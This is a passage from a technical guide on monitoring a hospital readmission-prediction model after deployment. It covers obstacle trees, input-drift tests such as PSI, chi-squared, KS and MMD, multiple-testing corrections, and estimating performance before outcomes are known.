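The 26–32% range is roughly two standard errors either side of 28.8% for a month's 1,000 patients. With no real change, chance would push the rate outside it about once every two years. But the check is not very sensitive. If the share who would return fell from 36% to the 34% threshold, the observed rate would fall only to 27.2%, well inside the range. Averaging over several months would make the check more sensitive but slower.

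The doctors check only 50 labels, but that is usually enough to detect a large change. If doctors had come to see observation stays as good care and nobody had told the data team, about 8 of the 50 labels would be wrong, and the check would raise an alert about 98% of the time. It would often miss a change that affected only one return in 50.

Each owner should be someone who can carry out the first action. A data scientist may be the first to see that nurses are reaching fewer patients, but only the nurse manager can move shifts to the evening. If staff agree on the action in advance, they don't have to argue about whether a 74% reach rate matters when it occurs. The plan can go out of date, just as the model's specification can, so it should carry a date and name who may change a threshold.

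### Finding what could go wrong

People tend to list the conditions they already have in mind. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) warn in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that the resulting goals and assumptions are often too ideal, and that some will fail from time to time. Obstacle analysis looks for those failures. An obstacle is a condition that could occur and would stop a goal from being met.

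Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, describe three steps. Analysts identify as many obstacles as they can to each goal at the bottom of the tree, then estimate how likely each obstacle is and how much harm it would do. Finally, they change the design to deal with the obstacles that are both likely and serious.

One way to identify obstacles is to ask what a goal needs and then suppose that it is missing. An ambulance can't reach a patient on time if it is stuck in a traffic jam for the whole journey, so a traffic jam is an obstacle. A nurse can't speak to a patient without the right phone number, so a wrong number is another. Analysts break obstacles down until someone can estimate how often each one happens.

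Some obstacles do harm only in combination. In the 2013 paper's example of an ambulance service, a crew gets lost if it is in an unfamiliar area and its satellite navigation isn't working. Other obstacles, such as a breakdown, can make an ambulance late by themselves. In the tree, AND joins obstacles that must occur together, and OR joins those that are each enough alone.

### Passing probabilities up to the goal

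The same paper gives a rule for each type of branch. If obstacle O requires both A and B, its probability is

P(O) = P(A) × P(B) × P(O | A, B)

The last term is the chance that O happens when both A and B do. If either A or B can cause O, analysts work out the chance that neither does, and subtract it from 1:

P(O) = 1 − [1 − P(A) × P(O | A)] × [1 − P(B) × P(O | B)]

In the example, 20% of ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, 10% have broken navigation, and 95% of crews with both problems get lost, so 1.9% of ambulances get lost (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95). A further 2% get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Nearly all the lost, stuck or broken-down ambulances arrive late, so the OR rule gives 4.3% late arrivals. The other 95.7% arrive within the 11 minutes allowed for the journey.

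Analysts can now carry this figure up to the main goal, an ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes of the report. Dispatchers must assign an ambulance in time, which they do in 98% of cases. The crew must then set off in time, which happens in 99.5% of the 60% of cases where the ambulance is at its station and 98% of those where it is on the road, or 98.9% overall. (The paper prints 98.4% for this step, apparently a slip, since its later results fit 98.9%.) Multiplying the three stages gives

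0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957 = 0.928

The service would meet its target in 92.8% of cases, but the standard requires 95%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recalculated the result for every combination of the three obstacles and found that the service would have to deal with at least two of them to reach 95%. Engineers who looked at each obstacle separately might have missed this, because no single obstacle would bring the service below 95%.

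The hospital can do a smaller version of the calculation. Suppose that 6% of patients' records contain a wrong phone number. Half of the patients with a correct number miss the first call, and for 30% of those, the nurse has no chance to ring again. If a second call always gets through, nurses fail to reach 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of the patients with correct numbers. They therefore speak to 0.94 × 0.85, or about 80%, of all patients, which matches the figure in the tree.

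Suppose winter illness leaves the nurses short-staffed, and the chance that they can't ring again rises from 30% to 50%. They then reach 0.94 × 0.75, or 70.5%, of patients. With the other figures unchanged, the calls avoid 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.705 × 0.25, or about 63, readmissions. The reach rate has fallen below its 75% threshold, but the calls still meet the goal of 60, so the nurse manager has some time to act.

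The calculation can also help the group decide what to improve. In normal conditions, correcting every phone number would avoid about 5 more readmissions a month, while always making a second call would avoid about 13 more. The group might therefore fund evening shifts before cleaning up its phone records.

### When failures come together

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent or each probability already takes the earlier events into account. The top line of the hospital's tree meets the second condition, because the 20% is by definition a share of the patients who would return, but events lower in the tree may not be independent.

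For example, the sickest patients may be the hardest to reach, because they are asleep or too breathless to talk. Suppose nurses reach 60% of the patients who would return and 91% of the others. The overall reach rate is still 80%, so the indicator looks normal. But the calls prevent only 15% of the returns (0.60 × 0.25), which is 54 readmissions instead of 72. Staff can check for this by comparing the reach rate for the highest-risk patients on the list with the rate for the rest.

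Two obstacles can also share a cause. The hospital calculation treats missing the first call and having no time for a second as unrelated. But on busy days nurses may ring at awkward hours, so that 80% of patients miss the first call, even if the average over all days is still 50%. If busy days account for all of the 30% of occasions when nurses can't ring again, they lose 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of the patients with correct numbers, rather than the 15% calculated by treating the obstacles as unrelated.

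The 2013 paper's proof that the subgoals in a well-formed tree are independent doesn't rule out cases like these. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call two goals dependent when meeting one either guarantees or rules out meeting the other. They show that no two subgoals are dependent in this sense if the tree has no gaps, contradictions or unnecessary parts. They then multiply the subgoals' probabilities, which is valid only under a stronger condition, that meeting one subgoal doesn't change the chance of meeting the other. For example, reaching a patient neither guarantees nor rules out that the patient is very sick, but the two can be strongly correlated.

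The paper suggests splitting a pair of dependent obstacles into three cases: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. This works if staff have data on how often each case happens. The three cases can't overlap, so their probabilities should be added, although the paper calls the cases independent.

Branches can also depend on each other because the same obstacle appears in several of them. For instance, a failure of the hospital's phone system would block both the first call and the second. In a later paper, *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde avoid double counting by turning the tree into a decision diagram that considers each obstacle only once on any path. They still multiply the probabilities of different obstacles, so the diagram wouldn't help with the busy days.

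The hospital should measure the reach rate directly where it can. The software can record whether a nurse spoke to each patient, and the resulting rate accounts for every dependence between the obstacles to a conversation. Staff can then detect a fall in the rate from these records and use the separate probabilities to explain it.

### Replacing estimates with measurements

Before release, many of the probabilities are guesses. For a model of ambulance dispatch in Brussels, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde asked five experienced paramedics to estimate how often various obstacles occurred. The published figures are fictitious for confidentiality, though the researchers call them realistic. When asked how often an assigned ambulance was away from its station, the paramedics gave most likely values between 4% and 40%, but the recorded rate was 50%.

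The method allows for such errors by asking each expert for a range and giving more weight to experts who do better when tested on quantities with known answers. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values from the combined ranges and works up the tree with each set to calculate a result for the main goal. The range of results shows how much the uncertainty affects the main goal, but the method can't correct an error that all the experts share.

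Measurements from the running system can show whether it is still likely enough to meet its main goal. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde attach a monitor to each obstacle at the bottom of the tree. Each monitor counts how often its obstacle occurs, and software uses the counts to recalculate the chance of meeting the main goal. If that chance falls below the required level, the software switches to one of several countermeasures that engineers prepared in advance. In their flood-warning example, a camera can replace a sensor that measures the water's speed. The hospital's "first action" column serves the same purpose, but a person carries out the action.

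Because every monitor belongs to an obstacle in the tree, staff can trace it back to the goal and see why they are collecting the data. The method also uses the highest rate in any state of the system instead of the average. The hospital would therefore look at the ward where nurses reach the smallest share of patients, since an 80% average could hide a ward at 50%. With few patients per ward, some wards would look bad by chance, and the researchers warn against adapting a system before there are enough observations.

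### Why teams find this difficult

Few engineers who build safety-critical systems seem to have a plan like the hospital's. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people, eight from five companies and two from universities. Most worked on vehicles, sensors or telecommunications. The researchers sorted the 17 challenges they identified into six groups: unexplained model decisions, missing conditions for runtime checks, missing guidelines for choosing data, the computing cost of monitors, unclear conditions of use, and unsuitable safety standards.

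Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for runtime checks. Many models give a confidence score with each prediction, but the interviewees didn't know how high it should be or what could go wrong when it was low. Heyn and colleagues recommend working out how the score relates to actual performance before using it as a monitor. The hospital's plan should include a confidence score only if staff can say which condition in the tree it checks.

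Vague requirements caused similar trouble. One interviewee's team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions" but couldn't say what that meant. "Complete records" would be just as vague in the hospital's plan unless the plan named a field and set a limit. Some obstacles were commercial. One engineer couldn't look inside a model because the supplier wouldn't share the details.

Heyn and colleagues also discuss traceability, the ability to follow a safety goal down to the data and monitors that support it. They say that engineers who can't specify the training data and the monitors can't trace the safety goals to the deployed system. They take this point from earlier research, and their interviews didn't measure how many systems lack such a trace. The interviews also can't show how common any of the problems are, because they covered only ten people from a few industries and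 the researchers relied on company contacts to suggest whom to interview. But they suggest that choosing an indicator is hard even for engineers with decades of experience.

*Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) provides a ready-made tree that can help with the data branch. Its four main goals are data quantity, quality, management and ethics. Beneath them are conditions such as completeness, freshness and privacy, some with indicators. Yamani and colleagues designed the tree to help people with little machine-learning experience choose a dataset before training, and tried it on two examples based on real projects. The hospital could use it as a checklist, but staff would still have to decide which conditions can change after release and how often to check them.

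Yamani and colleagues also describe a method by Ishikawa and Matsuno in which each goal starts as "feasibility unknown" and is relabeled "validated" or "invalidated" as results arrive. The hospital could label its tree this way. The 36% comes from its own records, but the 25% effect of a conversation might come from another hospital's results, in which case the tree should show that nobody has tested it locally.

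### What a small team can leave out

Full goal models take a lot of work. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's model of a car-sharing service has 39 goals and 98 obstacles. Their Brussels ambulance model in the study of expert estimates has 71 goals and 76 obstacles, and 47 of those obstacles needed a probability from data or from the paramedics.

Many of those estimates made little difference. Four of the 47 obstacles were each more than 90% certain to bring the service below its target, while 14 were certain not to do so alone. A small team can start with rough guesses and look more closely only at the obstacles that could matter. This requires caution, because obstacles that are harmless separately can still cause a failure together, as in the ambulance example.

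The hospital could skip the formal logic and decision diagrams and leave out branches that have little effect on the total. For example, if 1% of flagged patients speak a language that none of the nurses know, the calls prevent fewer readmissions, but the difference is less than one a month. The group may still want to track this, because those patients get no benefit from the calls.

A reasonable minimum would be the multiplication at the top of the tree and five rows of the plan: patients called, patients reached, return rates, complete records and correct labels. The software already holds the data for the first four, and the label check takes a doctor a few hours each quarter. A team that can't run a yearly trial can drop that row too, but it should mark the 20% as an untested assumption wherever it reports the number of readmissions avoided.

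## Detecting changes in the input data

The hospital group must wait 30 days to learn which patients returned, but the software receives discharge records the same day. Staff can therefore look for input drift weeks before they can measure the model's errors. After checking that the records are valid, they choose reference data, a time window, a measure of change, and an alert threshold. They then compare the new records with the reference data, both overall and for important subgroups.

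### Checking that the records are valid

A schema specifies the fields a record should contain, their types and units, and the values allowed in each. Software checks every new record against the schema and rejects errors such as an age of 430 or a discharge date before the admission date. It also counts the missing values in each field and checks freshness, or how recently each source sent new data. TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that Naveed and colleagues mention, infers a schema from existing data, calculates statistics and flags anomalies. Naveed and colleagues also list training-serving skew, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. For example, earlier admissions might be counted over 12 months in the training data but over six in the live software.

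A check can miss a fault if it runs at the wrong point or looks only at single values. If the software fills missing values with zeros, the completeness check has to run before that step, because afterwards no values appear to be missing. A range check on single patients won't catch scales that report pounds instead of kilograms, since a 70-kilogram patient would be recorded as 154 kilograms, which is a possible weight. But the average patient weight on the ward would more than double overnight, so staff should set ranges for daily averages too.

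Data can pass every check and still be misleading. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit-scoring model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry. The records are valid and the distribution really has changed, but nobody has become a riskier borrower.

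### Choosing the reference data and the window

The training data are the natural reference for checking whether patients still resemble those the model learned from. A recent month is a better reference for spotting sudden faults. After the group took over the hospital in the retirement town, for example, a comparison with the training data would raise the same alert every day, even if nothing had broken.

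However, a recent reference can hide gradual change. Suppose the share of patients over 80 starts at 20% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. With 10,000 patients a month, the standard error of a month-to-month comparison is about 0.57 points, so each monthly rise is too small to distinguish from noise. After two years, the share is 4.8 points above a fixed reference from the first month, a difference of more than eight standard errors. The hospital should keep both a fixed reference and a recent one. For features that vary with the seasons, it should compare each January with earlier Januaries.

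The window is the period of current data that goes into each comparison. A short window reveals changes quickly but contains few patients, while a long one can dilute a brief change. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths on general wards in Toronto. They used a rolling 14-day window, a little longer than the average stay. Pooling the data from the COVID-19 pandemic showed no shift, but the rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

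The same patient can also appear in both samples, which makes them look more alike than they should. To reduce this overlap, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) left 30 days between the two periods it compared.

### Measuring change in one feature

Suppose the hospital sorts patients into three bands by their number of admissions in the past year. In the reference month, 60% had none, 30% had one or two, and 10% had three or more. This month the shares are 50%, 32% and 18%. The plan's alert for incomplete records won't go off, because it is triggered by a rise in the share of patients with no admissions, and that share has fallen.

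The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit models, adds up the changes across the bands:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of reference patients in band j, and pⱼ is the share of current patients in that band. Each term is positive or zero, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a convention that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub*, a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper boundary at 0.2 instead.

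A chi-squared test asks how surprising the difference would be if the shares had not really changed. It compares the observed count O in each band of each sample with an expected count E:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 10,000 patients in each sample, the pooled shares are 55%, 31% and 14%, so the expected counts in each sample are 5,500, 3,100 and 1,400.

| Earlier admissions | Reference | Current | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to X² |
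|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 0.018 | 90.9 |
| One or two | 30% | 32% | 0.001 | 6.5 |
| Three or more | 10% | 18% | 0.047 | 228.6 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.067 | 326 |

The three shares must add up to 100%, so only two can vary freely, and the test has two degrees of freedom. Without a real change, X² would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of 326 therefore practically rules out chance, yet the PSI of 0.067 is below the customary threshold of 0.1.

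Both results are right because PSI measures how large the change is, while X² also depends on how much evidence there is for it. For small changes and samples of n and m patients, the two are related by

PSI ≈ X² × (1/n + 1/m)

In this example the right-hand side is 326 × 0.0002, or 0.065. If each sample had only 100 patients, with the same share in each band, the PSI would still be 0.067, but X² would be 3.26, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 patients in each sample, a shift of just over one percentage point from the lowest band to the highest would be statistically significant.

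Neither number shows whether the model has become less accurate, because changes that affect accuracy differently can produce the same PSI and X². Suppose the return rates in the three bands are 8%, 14% and 30%, which average 12% in the reference month. If the hospital is now admitting sicker patients and each band still returns at its old rate, the overall rate rises to 13.9%, and a model that uses these bands predicts that rise correctly. If instead the group has started importing records of stays at other hospitals, the PSI and X² are the same as in the first case, but the patients haven't changed and 12% still return. The model now predicts 13.9% because it treats the newly recorded stays as signs of extra risk.

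Even when the patients really are sicker, a simple model may become less accurate. Kourouklidis, Kolovos and colleagues point out in *A Domain-Specific Language for Monitoring ML Model Performance* (2023) that such a model may approximate the relation between inputs and outcomes well only within a certain range of values. If the true risk levels off after six admissions but the model keeps adding the same amount for each further admission, its errors grow as more patients have more than six.

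For a numerical feature such as age, bands discard detail, and the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test avoids this by comparing cumulative shares:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

F(x) is the share of patients with a value of x or less. In the example, the cumulative shares are 60%, 90% and 100% in the reference month and 50%, 82% and 100% now, so D is 0.10. The test suits continuous features such as age or blood pressure, but not categories without a natural order, such as wards, for which PSI or a chi-squared test is better. It can miss changes at the extremes, because a fault that affects 1% of records can't move D by more than 0.01.

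Like the chi-squared test, the KS test flags tiny changes in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, is 0.15%. They treat the original share as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups would raise the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level, although few lenders would act on such a small change.

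### Comparing many features at once

Tests on single features miss changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose half of all patients are over 75 and half take many medicines. In the reference month, the patients over 75 were the ones who took many medicines, but now age and medicine use are unrelated. Both shares are still 50%, so testing each feature separately detects no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two records, often k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ). The score is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, at a speed that σ sets. Then:

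MMD² = average k between reference records + average k between current records − 2 × average k between a reference and a current record

With three bands, this is easy to calculate if k is 1 for two patients in the same band and 0 otherwise. Two random reference patients share a band 46% of the time, two current patients 38.5% of the time, and one of each 41.4% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.46 + 0.385 − 2 × 0.414, or about 0.017. It would be zero if each band had the same share of patients in both samples. To judge whether the value could be due to chance, software shuffles the records between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples differ by at least as much.

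MMD suits a moderate number of numerical features, once engineers have put them on similar scales. It becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows. It also becomes slow with large samples because it compares every pair of records, and two samples of 10,000 patients contain about 200 million pairs. For this reason, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran it on no more than 1,000 new images at a time.

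A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can distinguish reference records from current ones. Engineers label the reference records 0 and the current ones 1, train a classifier on half of the combined records, and test it on the other half. If the samples come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. The best rule that uses only the three bands is to guess "reference" for patients with no earlier admissions and "current" for the rest. It is right for 60% of reference patients and 50% of current ones, or 55% overall. On 10,000 held-out records, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so 55% is ten standard errors above chance.

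This test suits large samples with many kinds of fields, and it can find combinations that nobody thought to check. It also ranks the current records by how much they differ from the reference, so staff can read the most unusual ones. Engineers first have to remove fields that are bound to change, such as the discharge date, or the classifier will tell current records from reference records almost perfectly using those fields alone.

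### Text and images

X-rays and discharge letters have no columns to sort into bands, so engineers can run each item through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists. Kore and colleagues turned each chest X-ray into 512 numbers and compared the sets of numbers with MMD. The hospital could do the same with discharge letters, or use a classifier two-sample test. It would have to keep the embedding network fixed, because a different network would produce different lists for the same letters. If the network changes, engineers need to embed the reference letters again.

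An alert based on embeddings is hard to interpret, because the embeddings may shift sharply when the hospital adopts a new letter template, even if the patients have not changed. Staff should therefore also track properties they can interpret directly, such as the length and language of letters, or the scanner settings for images. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, describes CheXstray, a system that combines scanner metadata, image embeddings and the model's predictions into one drift score. Most of the evidence here concerns images. Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work, and Kore and colleagues also call for tests on text.

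### Setting the threshold

By customary thresholds, the change in the hospital's example is minor under PSI but notable under two other measures. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing each band's change in share by √(q(1 − q)), then averaging the results with the reference shares as weights. The example scores 0.16, above the 0.1 they suggest as the threshold for a practically significant change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model for US veterans, used the standardised mean difference, which is the change in a feature's average divided by its standard deviation, also with a threshold of 0.1. In the hospital's example, the share of patients with three or more admissions scores 0.23 on this measure.

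The hospital can set a more useful threshold by estimating how a change in the data would affect the calls. For example, engineers could take last month's records, move 10% of the patients up a band to imitate a recording fault, and run the model again. If only 20 of the 1,000 names on the nurses' list changed, the hospital could ignore faults of that size in this feature. If 300 changed, it would need a lower threshold. The veterans' study also considered both how far each feature had moved and how strongly it affected the model's prediction.

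The threshold also has to be higher than the values that chance produces. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many samples of the current size from the reference shares, calculates the PSI of each, and finds the value that only 5% of them exceed. With the hospital's three bands, that value is about 0.0006 for 10,000 patients and 0.12 for 50. On a ward with 50 discharges, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about 8% of the time without any real change. If a band is empty in one sample, the PSI is infinite, so analysts merge small bands beforehand. A sensible rule is to raise an alert only when the change is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

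Under the hospital's plan, staff check every day whether the share of records showing no earlier stay is more than 5 percentage points above last year's. With about 333 discharges a day, chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once a month. The group could widen the margin to 10 points, which would make false alarms rare enough to ignore. The check would still catch a dropped field, because that would raise the share to 100%.

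### Testing 200 features every day

Kourouklidis and colleagues show how easily a team can set up an alert. In their example, software runs a KS test on one feature and emails a data scientist if the p-value is below 5%. But if the hospital runs such a test every day on each of 200 features, it should expect ten false alarms a day (200 × 0.05) even when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000.

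The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature raises an alert only if its p-value is below 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. That still allows false alarms on up to about 18 days a year on average. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that repeating a test on every new batch is invalid under continuous monitoring, which requires methods designed for repeated testing.

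The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the share of patients over 80 jumps from 20% to 27%, and staff compare one day's 333 discharges with a large reference sample. A test at the 5% level detects the jump 87% of the time without the correction, but only 34% of the time with it. Pooling three days of discharges raises the corrected test's detection rate to about 95% but delays the alert. With a single day's data, testing only the 20 features that most affect the predictions would raise the rate from 34% to 56%.

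Another option is the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 200, and raises an alert for that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. This helps when a fault affects many features at once, because the limit becomes less strict as more small p-values appear, but it helps little when only one feature has changed.

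Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, using an income dataset with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same distribution as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bands per feature and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 people, on 29 days with 100 people, and on fewer than two days with 200. The result for the smallest batches is roughly what theory predicts, since chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18.

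Singh's results for the KS test are harder to trust. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should raise at least one false alarm on about half of the days, but Singh reports fewer than one such day in 30. The counts are also identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so they don't support Singh's claim that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The "standard" tests may already have included the correction.

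### Checking subgroups

A change on one ward can disappear in the hospital's totals. Suppose a ward with 300 discharges a month goes from 60/30/10% in the three bands to 40/30/30%, while the rest of the hospital stays the same. The ward's PSI is 0.30 and its X² is 42, which both clearly signal a change. For the whole hospital, the PSI is 0.0004 and X² is about 2, which could easily be due to chance.

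Staff should therefore repeat the main comparisons by ward, hospital and age group, and for any other group that the model might serve badly. They can't test every feature in every group each day. With 20 wards and 200 features, that would mean 4,000 tests a day and an expected 200 false alarms without a correction. A monthly check of a few influential features in each group is more practical.

A test on the whole population may also detect changes in some groups better than in others. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with extra patients from one group and measured how much they had to replace before their detector detected the change. They had to replace 5% of the sample for patients aged 18 to 35, and 30% for patients over 65. The younger group made up only 6% of patients, so the extra 5% nearly doubled it, while those over 65 already made up 62%. But group size can't fully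 explain the difference, because the detector detected extra inpatients (57% of the total) more easily than extra outpatients (19%).

### Whether detected drift means lost performance

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared drift detectors on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, or removing examples of one class. The best method ran a KS test on each of the probabilities produced by an existing image classifier, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier two-sample test detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54% of the small shifts, though it detected all the large ones.

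Some of the shifts detected in the study were harmless. When a classifier trained on objects photographed from one side was tested on views from the other, the detector correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. The study also found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

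Kore and colleagues found a similar gap with real patients. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looked for 14 conditions. To study the arrival of COVID-19, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. A detector that combined image embeddings with the model's outputs picked up the first wave after a delay, but the model's average AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it) stayed about the same.

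The researchers conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. For the hospital, it matters more that detecting drift is a poor way to establish a loss of performance. Their evidence is limited because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the AUROC didn't measure how well the model handled the new disease. They also didn't correct for repeated tests, so some alarms may have been due to chance.

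Detection depended heavily on sample size. In a separate experiment that increased the share of male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images in each sample. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once 40% of the sample had been replaced with images of men. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference between drift and harm more directly. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as through brightness changes or blur, and gave them to two models. A monitor based on the models' embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while one based on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers also changed the embeddings in ways that did not affect the final layer's output, so every prediction stayed the same. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six of these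 tests, and the output monitor in none. Both models scored below the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, but two other models that passed a separate check showed the same pattern.

Badea and colleagues also tried to predict how much each alteration would harm the models. Signals based on outputs best predicted the rise in squared error of the probabilities, while a signal based on embeddings best predicted the fall in AUROC. A monitor may therefore work well for one kind of error and poorly for another.

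By contrast, Subasri and colleagues studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals and found that the shifts they detected coincided with worse predictions, either overall or in some groups. For example, after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When they moved a model from community to teaching hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but rose by 0.07 for younger patients. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

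Two features of the study may explain why drift coincided with harm. The detector compared the model's outputs, so it would tend to ignore changes that didn't affect predictions. The researchers also chose changes they thought might be harmful, such as the pandemic and differences between hospitals. A monitor that tests every feature every day would detect many more trivial changes.

A model's performance can also fall without triggering an alert. In the simulations in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), concept drift substantially reduced the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct. KS tests on the inputs did not detect the drift because the distribution of the inputs had not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites earlier work in which measures of feature drift correlated only weakly with lost performance.

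The share of alerts that will matter depends on the hospital's model, its patients and the features it tests, so the hospital can't get that figure from these studies. Staff can find it by logging every alert and checking, once the 30 days are up, whether the model's errors rose. Until they have that record, an alert about the inputs is enough reason to investigate, but not to retrain the model.

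## Estimating performance before the outcomes are known

While staff investigate an alert about the inputs, the nurses keep working from the model's list, so the hospital group needs to know roughly how good that list still is. But the group waits 30 days for each outcome. A lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and a team whose model predicts five-year survival after cancer treatment must wait five years.

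Until the new outcomes are known, engineers have old records with outcomes, new records without them, and the model's predictions for both. They can estimate current performance from these if they assume something about how the missing outcomes relate to the records. They usually assume covariate shift, meaning that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. The hospital most needs to estimate the share of the 1,000 flagged patients who would return without a call, which was 36% when the model was released.

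### Averaging the model's scores

Suppose the model gives 200 of the flagged patients a 60% risk of returning, 300 a 40% risk and 500 a 24% risk. The scores are calibrated if patients with a score of v return at a rate of v:

P(Y = 1 | score = v) = v

In that case, staff should expect 120 returns from each of the three groups, or 360 in all. The average score of the flagged patients is therefore an estimate of their true rate:

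estimated rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n = 360 / 1,000 = 36%

This method is called confidence-based estimation. Engineers first check the model's calibration on labelled reference data. If 40% of patients with a raw score of 50% returned, they fit a mapping that turns 50% into 40% and average the corrected scores instead of the raw ones. The hospital's scores predict how likely a patient is to return if no nurse calls, so the reference data have to come from before the calls began or from patients the nurses didn't call.

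The scores can also be used to estimate other measures. Across all 10,000 patients they add up to 1,200 expected returns, of which 360 are on the list, so the list catches 30% of returns. If a flag counts as a prediction of return, the model is correct for 360 flagged patients and 8,160 unflagged ones, an accuracy of 85.2%. A model that flagged nobody would be 88% accurate, so accuracy can be a poor measure when outcomes are rare. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) criticises most earlier methods for estimating only accuracy.

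*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy if the scores are calibrated on the new data. This means the estimate is right on average and gets closer to the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. The paper also derives a confidence interval from the individual scores. For the flagged patients, the variance of the number of returns is the sum of s(1 − s), about 211, so the standard deviation is 14.5. The 95% range for the share who return is about 33% to 39%, but it accounts only for chance in the outcomes and would be wrong if the scores were no longer calibrated.

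Białek and colleagues extend the theory to imperfect calibration. For measures that average a value over individual cases, such as accuracy, the estimate's error can't exceed the average calibration error. The estimate's error can be smaller, because opposite errors cancel. If 55% of patients with a 60% score returned, and 26% of those with a 24% score, the calibration error would average 2 percentage points, but the flagged patients would still have 360 returns.

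A change in the mix of patients can make a model miscalibrated even when P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a quarter of the patients with a 40% score are over 80 and return at 52%, and the rest return at 36%. The score is right for the group as a whole. If over-80s become half of the group, its return rate rises to 44%, but the score remains 40%.

### Reweighting the old outcomes

Importance weighting corrects for this by counting some of the old patients more heavily than others. Each old record gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common such records are now compared with before:

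w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x)

Among patients with a 40% score, the share of over-80s has risen from 25% to 50%, so each old record of an over-80 gets a weight of 2. The share of younger patients has fallen from 75% to 50%, so each of their old records gets a weight of ⅔. The weighted return rate is 0.25 × 2 × 52% + 0.75 × ⅔ × 36% = 44%, which is correct.

With many fields, engineers can't count how common each kind of record is. Instead they train a classifier to tell new records from old ones, as in the classifier two-sample test, and convert its output into a weight. If h(x) is the classifier's probability that a record is new, then

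w(x) = (number of old records / number of new records) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

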